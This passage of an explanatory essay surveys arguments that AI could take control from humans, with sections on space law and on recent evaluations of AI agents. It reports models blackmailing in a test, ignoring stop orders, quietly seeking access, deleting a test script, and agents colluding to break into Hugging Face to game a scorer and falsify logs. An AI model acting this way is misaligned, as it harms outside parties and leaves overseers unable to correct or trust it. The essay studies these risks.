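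According to one reply in the discussion of Stone's post, growth on Earth may decide who controls the Solar System before expansion begins. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world economy begins to double its output every year while everyone else's grows by 3%. After ten years it could have more than 99% of the world's output without launching anything. Control of the Solar System would then follow from its dominance on Earth. Stone's second stage matters most if several powers automate at about the same pace, so that none of them becomes dominant on Earth.

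Another reply is that rivals would act early. Other governments would see the launches, and those with nuclear weapons or anti-satellite missiles could threaten the project while it was still small. They might also rush to build their own. This seems right for the early years, when the machines would still need supplies from Earth and their owner would still have cities to lose, but it becomes less convincing as the industry grows. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the machines dismantle most of Mercury in the last four of 31 years, so a project could look manageable for decades and then become unstoppable within a few years. An AI that had seized control could pursue the same expansion, and it would have no cities for rivals to threaten.

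Control of the Solar System is a less certain route to control of the galaxy than Stone's scheme suggests. A slow probe of the kind Barlow describes would need about a day and a half of the world's present energy supply, so the loser on Earth could perhaps still launch one. The owner of a Dyson swarm could overtake it with a faster probe, since the trip to Proxima Centauri takes a little over five years at 80% of light speed and 420 years at 1%. But the owner would have to notice the launch, reach every star that the loser was aiming for, and keep control of them all from light years away.

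### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds the United States, Russia, China and more than a hundred other countries. Article II forbids any nation to appropriate outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way, so no country can annex Mercury, however many machines it has there. Under Article VI, governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and are responsible for it. In 2020, the terms of service for SpaceX's Starlink service asked customers to "recognize Mars as a free planet" beyond the authority of any government on Earth. Such a contract cannot override the treaty, and the US government would still be responsible for a SpaceX settlement.

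The treaty is less clear on whether a company may own what it digs up. Article I lets every country explore and use space freely, but the treaty has no rule on extracted material. The United States passed a law in 2015 that gives its citizens ownership of resources they obtain from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. About sixty countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles under which extraction does not in itself count as appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than twenty countries have joined it, none of them a leading space power.

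If a company may lawfully own what it extracts, it could take a planet apart without claiming to own the planet. The Outer Space Treaty was written with territorial claims and bases in mind, and it sets no limit on how much material anyone may remove or how much sunlight anyone may collect. A country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, so the builders of a Dyson swarm could own each satellite in it, even though nobody may own the region the swarm fills. Article IX requires governments to consult one another before doing something that could harm others' activities, but it doesn't give any government a veto.

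Supervision also has gaps. The FCC licenses satellites because they use radio, but Starmind would use lasers for nearly all communication and radio only as a backup. A satellite with no radio would need no spectrum licence from the FCC. The treaty has no court or police of its own, and any country can leave it with one year's notice. At the fastest growth rates in the table above, a year is long enough for whoever has a small lead to end up with nearly everything.

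## Why do some writers expect AI to take control from humans?

Anyone who raced to build industry across the Solar System would depend on AI to run it, and some writers expect the AI to end up in charge. Their argument has four steps:

1. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Training may give the systems goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so the systems will seek both.
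4. A sufficiently capable system could win a struggle with humans.

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself and acquire resources. Bostrom built a fuller argument around this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would leave people less time to correct mistakes, but the argument doesn't depend on one.

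### Would an AI have goals, and which ones?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He expects companies to want such systems because many valuable jobs involve planning, though he allows that a collection of narrow programs might do the same work.

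In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares doubts that anyone could get the results without the planning. He argues that a system able to design a working microscopic machine must concentrate on the few facts that decide whether the machine will work, and he already counts that as planning towards an objective. Carlsmith wonders whether such a system might instead carry out one clever plan without being able to plan in general, like a squirrel that hides nuts for the winter but takes few other steps to survive it.

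Intelligence alone would not give a system good goals. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI built to lose at chess. If it became more intelligent, it would get better at losing but never discover that it ought to win. The thesis covers only what is possible, however, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and particular goals might tend to go together in practice.

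Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, not by writing its goals line by line, and several different goals could produce the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. Their descendants like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Something similar has happened in simple AI systems. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful it ignored the chests.

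The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that more capable systems are much less likely to make such mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

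The refusal shows that the model knows what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to know this too, but they doubt that the knowledge would determine its actions. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and rebels once it is strong enough to succeed. Carlsmith adds that such a system might keep behaving well long after its release. This answers Thorstad's example but makes the fear harder to test, because a good system and a patient bad one would give the same reply.

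### Why the demand for resources leads to space

Omohundro gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These actions would help it win more games, since it can't play while switched off and wins more often with more computing power.

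Bostrom lists five means that would serve almost any end: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. Keeping one's goals is on the list because an AI that let its makers change its goal would stop working towards the old one. The change is a loss by the standard of the old goal, so the AI has a reason to prevent it.

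The demand for resources leads to expansion into space, since nearly all matter and energy is beyond Earth. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. He estimated that the fastest probes could reach about 2×10^20 stars. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable also expands into space after wiping out humanity. Unlike the minds that Kurzweil expects to wake up the universe, these machines have no interest in space for its own sake. They also don't need to hate people to act against them, since, as Carlsmith points out, people might threaten an AI's plans or compete with it for resources.

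An AI with a modest goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might have no reason to expand once it had made them. Bostrom answered that the AI could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, and might use unlimited resources to keep checking. That is true only of a system that values every tiny gain in certainty, however many resources it takes. A system that needed only 99% certainty would not expand into space to keep checking.

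Expansion across the galaxy also requires patience. Suppose an AI values things 1% less for every year it has to wait. Resources that arrive in a thousand years would then be worth about a 20,000th as much as the same resources today, and resources from another galaxy would be worth practically nothing. Such an AI might still fight for control of the Earth and the Sun, but it would have no reason to send probes to Andromeda.

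### Could an AI win?

Carlsmith lists many ways a computer system could gain power even though it has no army. It could earn money and pay people, or persuade, deceive and blackmail them. It could influence politics, develop new technology, and run many copies of itself that coordinate better than any human group. Much of this could happen peacefully, by selling useful services, and weapons might matter only at the end.

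*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage. An intelligence explosion would keep widening the leader's head start. The leader could then develop drone swarms, or cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating. Some writers expect a state to end up with this advantage, and others expect the AI to. According to Amadori and colleagues, the two groups agree about how powerful superintelligence would be but disagree about whether its operators could control it.

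Soares thinks intelligence is the main thing an attacker lacks. An AI that understood proteins well enough could design microscopic machines, order the materials online, and hire people to assemble them without meeting anyone. The machines would spread quietly into every human body and then kill everyone at once. He expects this ability to arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90% right doesn't produce a machine that does 90% of the damage. Carlsmith points out that the first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet and took years to improve. Similarly, an AI that could almost build such machines might reveal the danger while people could still act.

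Carlsmith thinks it plausible that early AI failures would be harmful but containable, and that people would respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Accidents at nuclear power stations similarly led several countries to build fewer of them. Such responses give people little protection if AI improves so quickly that the first serious failure leaves no chance to respond, or if systems with bad goals wait to act until they can take control.

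### A theorem about seeking power

The claim that most goals favour self-preservation can follow from mathematics alone, without assuming that machines have human instincts, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) showed in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and an agent whose actions move it from state to state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

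Imagine a robot with two possible actions. It can switch itself off, which is permanent, or go through a door and settle for good in one of three rooms. Only the reward in the final state matters, because the robot will stay there forever. Now draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of happening. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward:

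P(switching off is optimal) = 1/4

P(going through the door is optimal) = 3/4

Some writers expect AI to take control from humans partly because, for most goals, avoiding shutdown leaves an AI more ways to succeed. In a simple example, a robot can either shut down or go through a door and choose one of n rooms. If each of these n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best meets its goal, the probability that the door is the better choice is n/(n + 1), or 99% with 99 rooms. The robot would therefore usually avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

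Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in six of these, and going through the door is optimal in the other 18. For a small world with the same structure, they proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the ways to arrange any set of rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters. It also suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

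Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, V* is the highest total reward the agent could collect from there, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The discount rate γ is a number below 1 that sets how much each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state behind the door has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Power in this sense is an ability to achieve many possible goals, and it need not involve power over anyone else. Seeking it is not always optimal. In another of their examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour.

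The theorem doesn't describe trained AI systems, partly because designers don't assign rewards at random. They try to choose good ones, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad gives the example of an old woman who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her and strongly disvalues robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most ways of reassigning those values among these actions would favour a crime, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one.

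The number of states also depends on how someone divides up the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had seven final states in place of the single off state, entering it would be optimal for the robot seven times in ten. Engineers could then make AI safe just by adding more harmless states. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between these states, the number of states is a poor guide to whether the agent would accept being switched off.

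Trained systems are also rarely optimal, and they see only part of the world. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply to such systems but haven't proved it. They only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

### Carlsmith's estimate

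Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning, strategically aware systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
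| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value the future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the product to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, and kept that figure in the *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He never claimed the numbers were precise. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

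Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of several premises tends to give too low an estimate. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each added premise lowers the estimate. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%. A disaster might also happen in a way the list leaves out.

Premises can also share a cause, which is a subtler problem. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that a catastrophe requires three separate failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers the failures separately will give each a probability of 50% and calculate a total risk of 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because if one failure happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the others are much more likely. Carlsmith's method asks for probabilities that already take this into account,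 so his multiplication is valid. But it is difficult to judge each premise as someone would in a world where the earlier ones had already come true.

Carlsmith had already listed all of these problems. He replied that some outcomes do require several things to happen, and that a shorter argument can hide these requirements. When he regrouped his own argument into three premises, he gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which still comes to about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, and thought even that too low. The number of premises therefore explains little of their disagreement. Soares thinks it almost certain that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look useful, and that the world will fail to contain the dangerous ones. Carlsmith considers both unlikely.

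### A sudden takeover and a slow one

The race ending of *AI 2027* describes one way the four steps could happen. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, a system that surpasses every human AI researcher and cares more about succeeding at its work than about obeying its makers. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese competitor is only months behind, so the committee in charge keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

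Agent-5 gains influence mostly by giving excellent advice. China's leading AI also has its own goals, and the two systems agree to share the future. They present the deal to their governments as a peace treaty. They wait until they have enough robots to manage without people, then release biological weapons. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies. Later the AI creates human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does, because that satisfies some of the drives left over from its training.

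In *AI 2027*, the killing is sudden, but by then people have spent more than two years handing over authority to AI. Nobody attacks in gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues argue could happen without any single great advance in AI. Companies, states and media would each have reasons to replace people with AI, and each replacement would make the next one easier. For example, a company that no longer needed workers could spend its profits on lobbying a government that no longer needed those workers' taxes. Since no AI has to disobey its owner for this to happen, making each system obedient could prevent the takeover in *AI 2027* without preventing gradual disempowerment.

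*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path in detail. AI becomes capable and cheap enough to use almost everywhere, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to live. People could instead live on shares or government payments, but they would then depend on companies and states over which they had less and less influence.

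*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts also assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption needs its own argument. People who had lost their incomes might strike, riot or vote to ban the machines while they still had some power. AI systems also depend on chip factories and power stations, which a society in turmoil might fail to keep running. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of power could be prevented, but that this would take international coordination, extensive regulation and much more research.

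If AI took control gradually, an economy run by machines might also expand beyond Earth, because competing companies and states would gain from the extra energy and materials. This could happen even if no single AI had a goal that required it.

### Would power be worth any price to an AI?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but thinks this falls far short of showing that AI would take over. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Few people want to rule the world. An AI with slightly wrong goals might be similar. One that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but harmless. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about people losing control, or that wants something else so much that nothing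 outweighs it.

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list by considering agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires, and keep their later choices open. He found no such tendency towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources. Thorstad reports Gallow's further point that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

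These arguments show that a takeover doesn't follow from rationality alone, but an AI's goals could still lead to one. Thorstad's restraint depends on his other values, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training will reliably produce such values in an AI. Their argument requires only the AIs that companies build to be dangerous, not most possible minds. Their near-certainty is harder to support, because it requires training to fail badly nearly every time.

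The size of the universe gives an AI more to gain by taking control, since even one that cared moderately about people might put 10^20 stars first. But the AI would also lose little by sparing people, because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that an AI with a Dyson swarm could leave the planet alone and give up almost no energy. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answered that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger money merely because he would never miss it. The AI would have to care about people at least slightly. Even if it did spare the Earth, humans would have lost control of everything else.

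### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a superintelligence escaping human control. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because companies had to reorganise their work around it. They expect AI to spread through the economy just as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would give people time to learn to monitor AI systems and limit what they can do, and people could use other AI systems to help.

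Narayanan and Kapoor also think the paperclip story gets the order of events wrong. Nobody would put an AI in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work. A system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor tasks first, so it would never be given control of the world's factories.

Their argument applies well to a clumsy AI but less well to a treacherous one, which would do minor tasks perfectly in order to be given major ones. The argument also assumes that users will be cautious, but Carlsmith expects the least careful companies and governments to deploy risky systems first, and others to follow to avoid falling behind.

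Requiring reliability offers even less protection against gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over control because the machines have proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI, which would keep people in charge. But supervisors cost money and slow the machines down, so a company that employed them could lose business to one that didn't, unless the law required supervisors at both.

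## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show about takeover?

Carlsmith and others who take the danger of a takeover seriously mostly have in mind systems more capable than any that exist. Researchers can still look in existing systems for weaker forms of the behaviour a takeover would involve, such as resisting shutdown, deceiving people, or taking more access than a task requires. The results are hard to interpret because experimenters often have to build situations that invite misbehaviour in order to see it.

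### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known test in 2025. A model plays an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to replace the model and is having an affair. This gives the model a motive and the means to blackmail him, though nobody suggests it.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models and found blackmail rates of 79% to 96%. Models often resorted to blackmail even after being directly ordered not to do harm. These rates can't be typical of all models, because a follow-up by Gomez found an average of about 39% across ten models. When Gomez gave the models an outside channel for raising concerns, the average fell to 1.2%, so most of the blackmail depended on the models lacking such a channel.

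*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticises this kind of research by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes and rarely asked how often an ape would produce the same signs by chance. When one of them studied hours of video, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting their chimpanzee, Nim.

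Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. Many studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe the results as if the models had human desires. The blackmail test is one of their examples. Anthropic concedes in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put the model under strong pressure.

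They also suspect that the menacing story accounts for much of the alarm. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then says another is better. If the model wavers, nobody worries about human extinction. A model told to finish its work no matter what, and also to let itself be shut down, faces the same sort of conflict. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one.

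The comparison with an actor is less reassuring when the model has a real email account, because a blackmail threat harms its victim even if the model is only playing a part. Models also blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real, which would be odd if they were knowingly playing a part. But Summerfield and colleagues are right that the test can't show how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

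A better control would compare the same choice with and without the threat, as *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes. The experimenter finds dilemmas that a model answers the same way every time, then changes them so that the usual answer would threaten the model's survival. If the answer changes, the threat is the likely cause.

Newer results on the blackmail scenario look better. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) recreated it, along with a companion scenario about corporate espionage. Every model clearly refused to spy, and in the blackmail scenario the models either refused or their answers broke off during what looked like a refusal. But Anthropic's scenarios had been public for about a year by then, so developers could have trained their models on them. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public tests.

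### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained models on rules against covert action, and the models then broke those rules less often. This is evidence that training can improve a model's conduct. It is weaker evidence that it can improve the model's goals, because a model could also score better by learning to recognise tests.

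Some of the tests also had no clear right answer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that two of them checked whether a model would secretly report illegal activity to the American or Chinese authorities. The study did not specify what the model should do. A lower rate of secret reporting might mean that the model had become more open with its user or just that it had stopped reporting crimes.

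### Will a model stop when someone tells it to?

Shutdown is a more direct test, because an AI that accepts it is much easier to control. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) doing programming work, rather than an invented story. Some recordings came from two standard sets of test problems and others from real developers' sessions. At ten different points, the study inserted an order to stop. The orders gave six reasons for stopping, or in one case none, and the agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the order was genuine. Across seven models, this made 63,000 tests.

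The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of problems, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% in the developers' sessions, for a total of roughly 1,200 failures. The agent had first confirmed that the order to stop was genuine in only about 300 of these, or 0.5% of all tests.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version without the signature check. They also hid false stop orders, which the agents were supposed to ignore, in files that the agents read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the problem set with the most failures.

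| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

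Anthropic's Fable 5 looks defiant in the middle column, but it always stopped when it could check the order, and it obeyed only one false order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient mainly because it stopped for almost anyone. A test that gives agents no way to confirm orders therefore can't distinguish resistance from caution about impostors. But caution may not explain most of the failures, because in 77% of those without the check, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

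Biyani and colleagues also sorted the failures by the reason the agent gave. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the setting, the agent said the task mattered more. In others it expressed doubts about the order or claimed the work was nearly done, and in many it gave no reason. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but then chose the "defer" option, which looks more like a mistake than a rebellion.

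A wish to survive was not among the main categories. This is consistent with Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown only to win more games. But a trained habit of finishing jobs would produce the same behaviour without any planning. The agents in these tests mostly kept working, which is very different from copying themselves to another machine.

### Do models take power that they don't need?

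In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether AI models would seek power without being asked to. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them routine maintenance tasks. Each task had an adequate honest solution, but extra access would have been useful. For example, a model setting up secure logins could quietly add a key of its own. Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks.

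After correction for the judge's errors, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and it often began the next job in the queue without waiting for instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion. To check that their method could detect power-seeking, they told one model to acquire privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged every run.

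In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. If models had a strong drive for self-preservation, the warning should have increased power-seeking. With the threat alone, the judge flagged 1% of tasks, compared with 2% without it, though the experiment was too small to detect slight effects. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to fix jobs it had failed, and it openly gave the 70% threshold as its reason.

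Cheating was a clearer problem than power-seeking for some models. After struggling for 15 steps to configure a server, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 deleted the script meant to test its work. Power-seeking was also more common on harder tasks. The judge flagged it in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps per task, which they suggest may be too few for a model to benefit from accumulating power.

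### The attack on Hugging Face

In a far more serious incident in July 2026, agents with much more time to work broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the records. Two were from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

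*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack began. 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym problems may be impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents with impossible problems started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of these agents found a place where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

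Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those using the message board at the time joined in, partly because they tended to help their peers. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain that tendency.

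The set-up contributed a great deal to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to hack, had switched off some safeguards for the test, and had unknowingly given many of them impossible problems. But nobody told them to contact one another, attack an outside company or falsify records of their own actions, and their instructions allowed only the intended way of solving the problems.

OpenAI called the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agents broke into Hugging Face because access would help them with that task. OpenAI's explanation fits the takeover argument quite well, because Bostrom's paperclip machine also does its damage as a by-product of pursuing a task.

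The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems protect themselves. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. An agent concerned only with its own survival or success would have had little reason to volunteer.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot". But the investigation had important limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and analysed most of the records using GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They did not notice the model lying, but couldn't rule it out. They also had no mandate to study whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

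### Incidents since the attack

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company. His office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). No court has examined the allegations, and OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has the same problem. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 80 incidents without knowing how many tests the company ran.

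Two days later OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI tentatively suggested that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their data. If so, training meant to make the model safer had an unintended effect.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs also set AI agents an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), which relays a report by BleepingComputer, says about 40 agents then probed the website of Epoch AI, which runs the real mathematics test. Some posed as its staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4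 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but the instruction never to give up makes this weaker evidence of spontaneous misbehaviour than the July attack.

People can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. In November, after failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

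### The developers' own ratings

Anthropic publishes estimates of how likely its models are to cause harm by acting against their makers' intentions. The contents page of the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 lists the finding "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals", with misbehaviour limited to particular contexts. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, rates the risk from Fable 5 as very low and reports no new worrying properties in Opus 5. But thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a qualification that the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year.

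Anthropic has a commercial interest in these ratings, but independent researchers have also reported good results for its models. Biyani and colleagues found that Fable 5 almost always stopped when it could confirm an order. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are "more confident than the methods warrant" because they rely on comparisons that the company's own findings put in doubt, though it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

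One of Anthropic's reasons for confidence will also weaken as models become more capable. The report on Opus 4.6 argues that the model could not have undermined the company's tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

### Which steps of the takeover argument have support?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rates them on whether they measured what they claimed to measure and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. The ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean improbable. The table lists these ratings and some later evidence alongside the four steps of the takeover argument.

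| Step | Ratings of the earlier studies | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems pursue goals | Agency: weakly plausible | Agents kept working for days to pass a test |
| Training gives them unintended goals | Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation: weakly plausible | Agents cheated against instructions, in SysAdmin and in July |
| They seek resources and self-preservation | Self-preservation: weakly plausible | Models rarely took unneeded power or ignored a confirmed order to stop |
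| They could win a struggle with humans | Deception and persuasion: weakly plausible. Self-copying: speculative. Awareness of their own situation: weakly implausible | Hundreds of agents broke into one company |

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that fits the training but leads to bad behaviour elsewhere, as when an AI collected keys instead of opening chests. Evidence for unintended behaviour is the strongest of the four, because it now comes from real incidents as well as laboratory tests. Uuk and colleagues excluded cases in which people voluntarily hand over control, so none of this is evidence for or against gradual disempowerment.

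Stable long-term goals remain untested. The July agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, and there is no evidence that any of them wanted to pass in order to achieve a further aim. But their notes could outlast them. A new agent with the same problem as the agent that had started the message board received a file of research and continued the work. A group of agents might therefore pursue an aim for longer than any member exists.

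Good behaviour in a test can't rule out the patient, deceptive AI that Bostrom described. But the July agents were unlikely to be that kind of AI, because they discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning and made little effort to disguise it, even though they worked hard to falsify the records of their actions.

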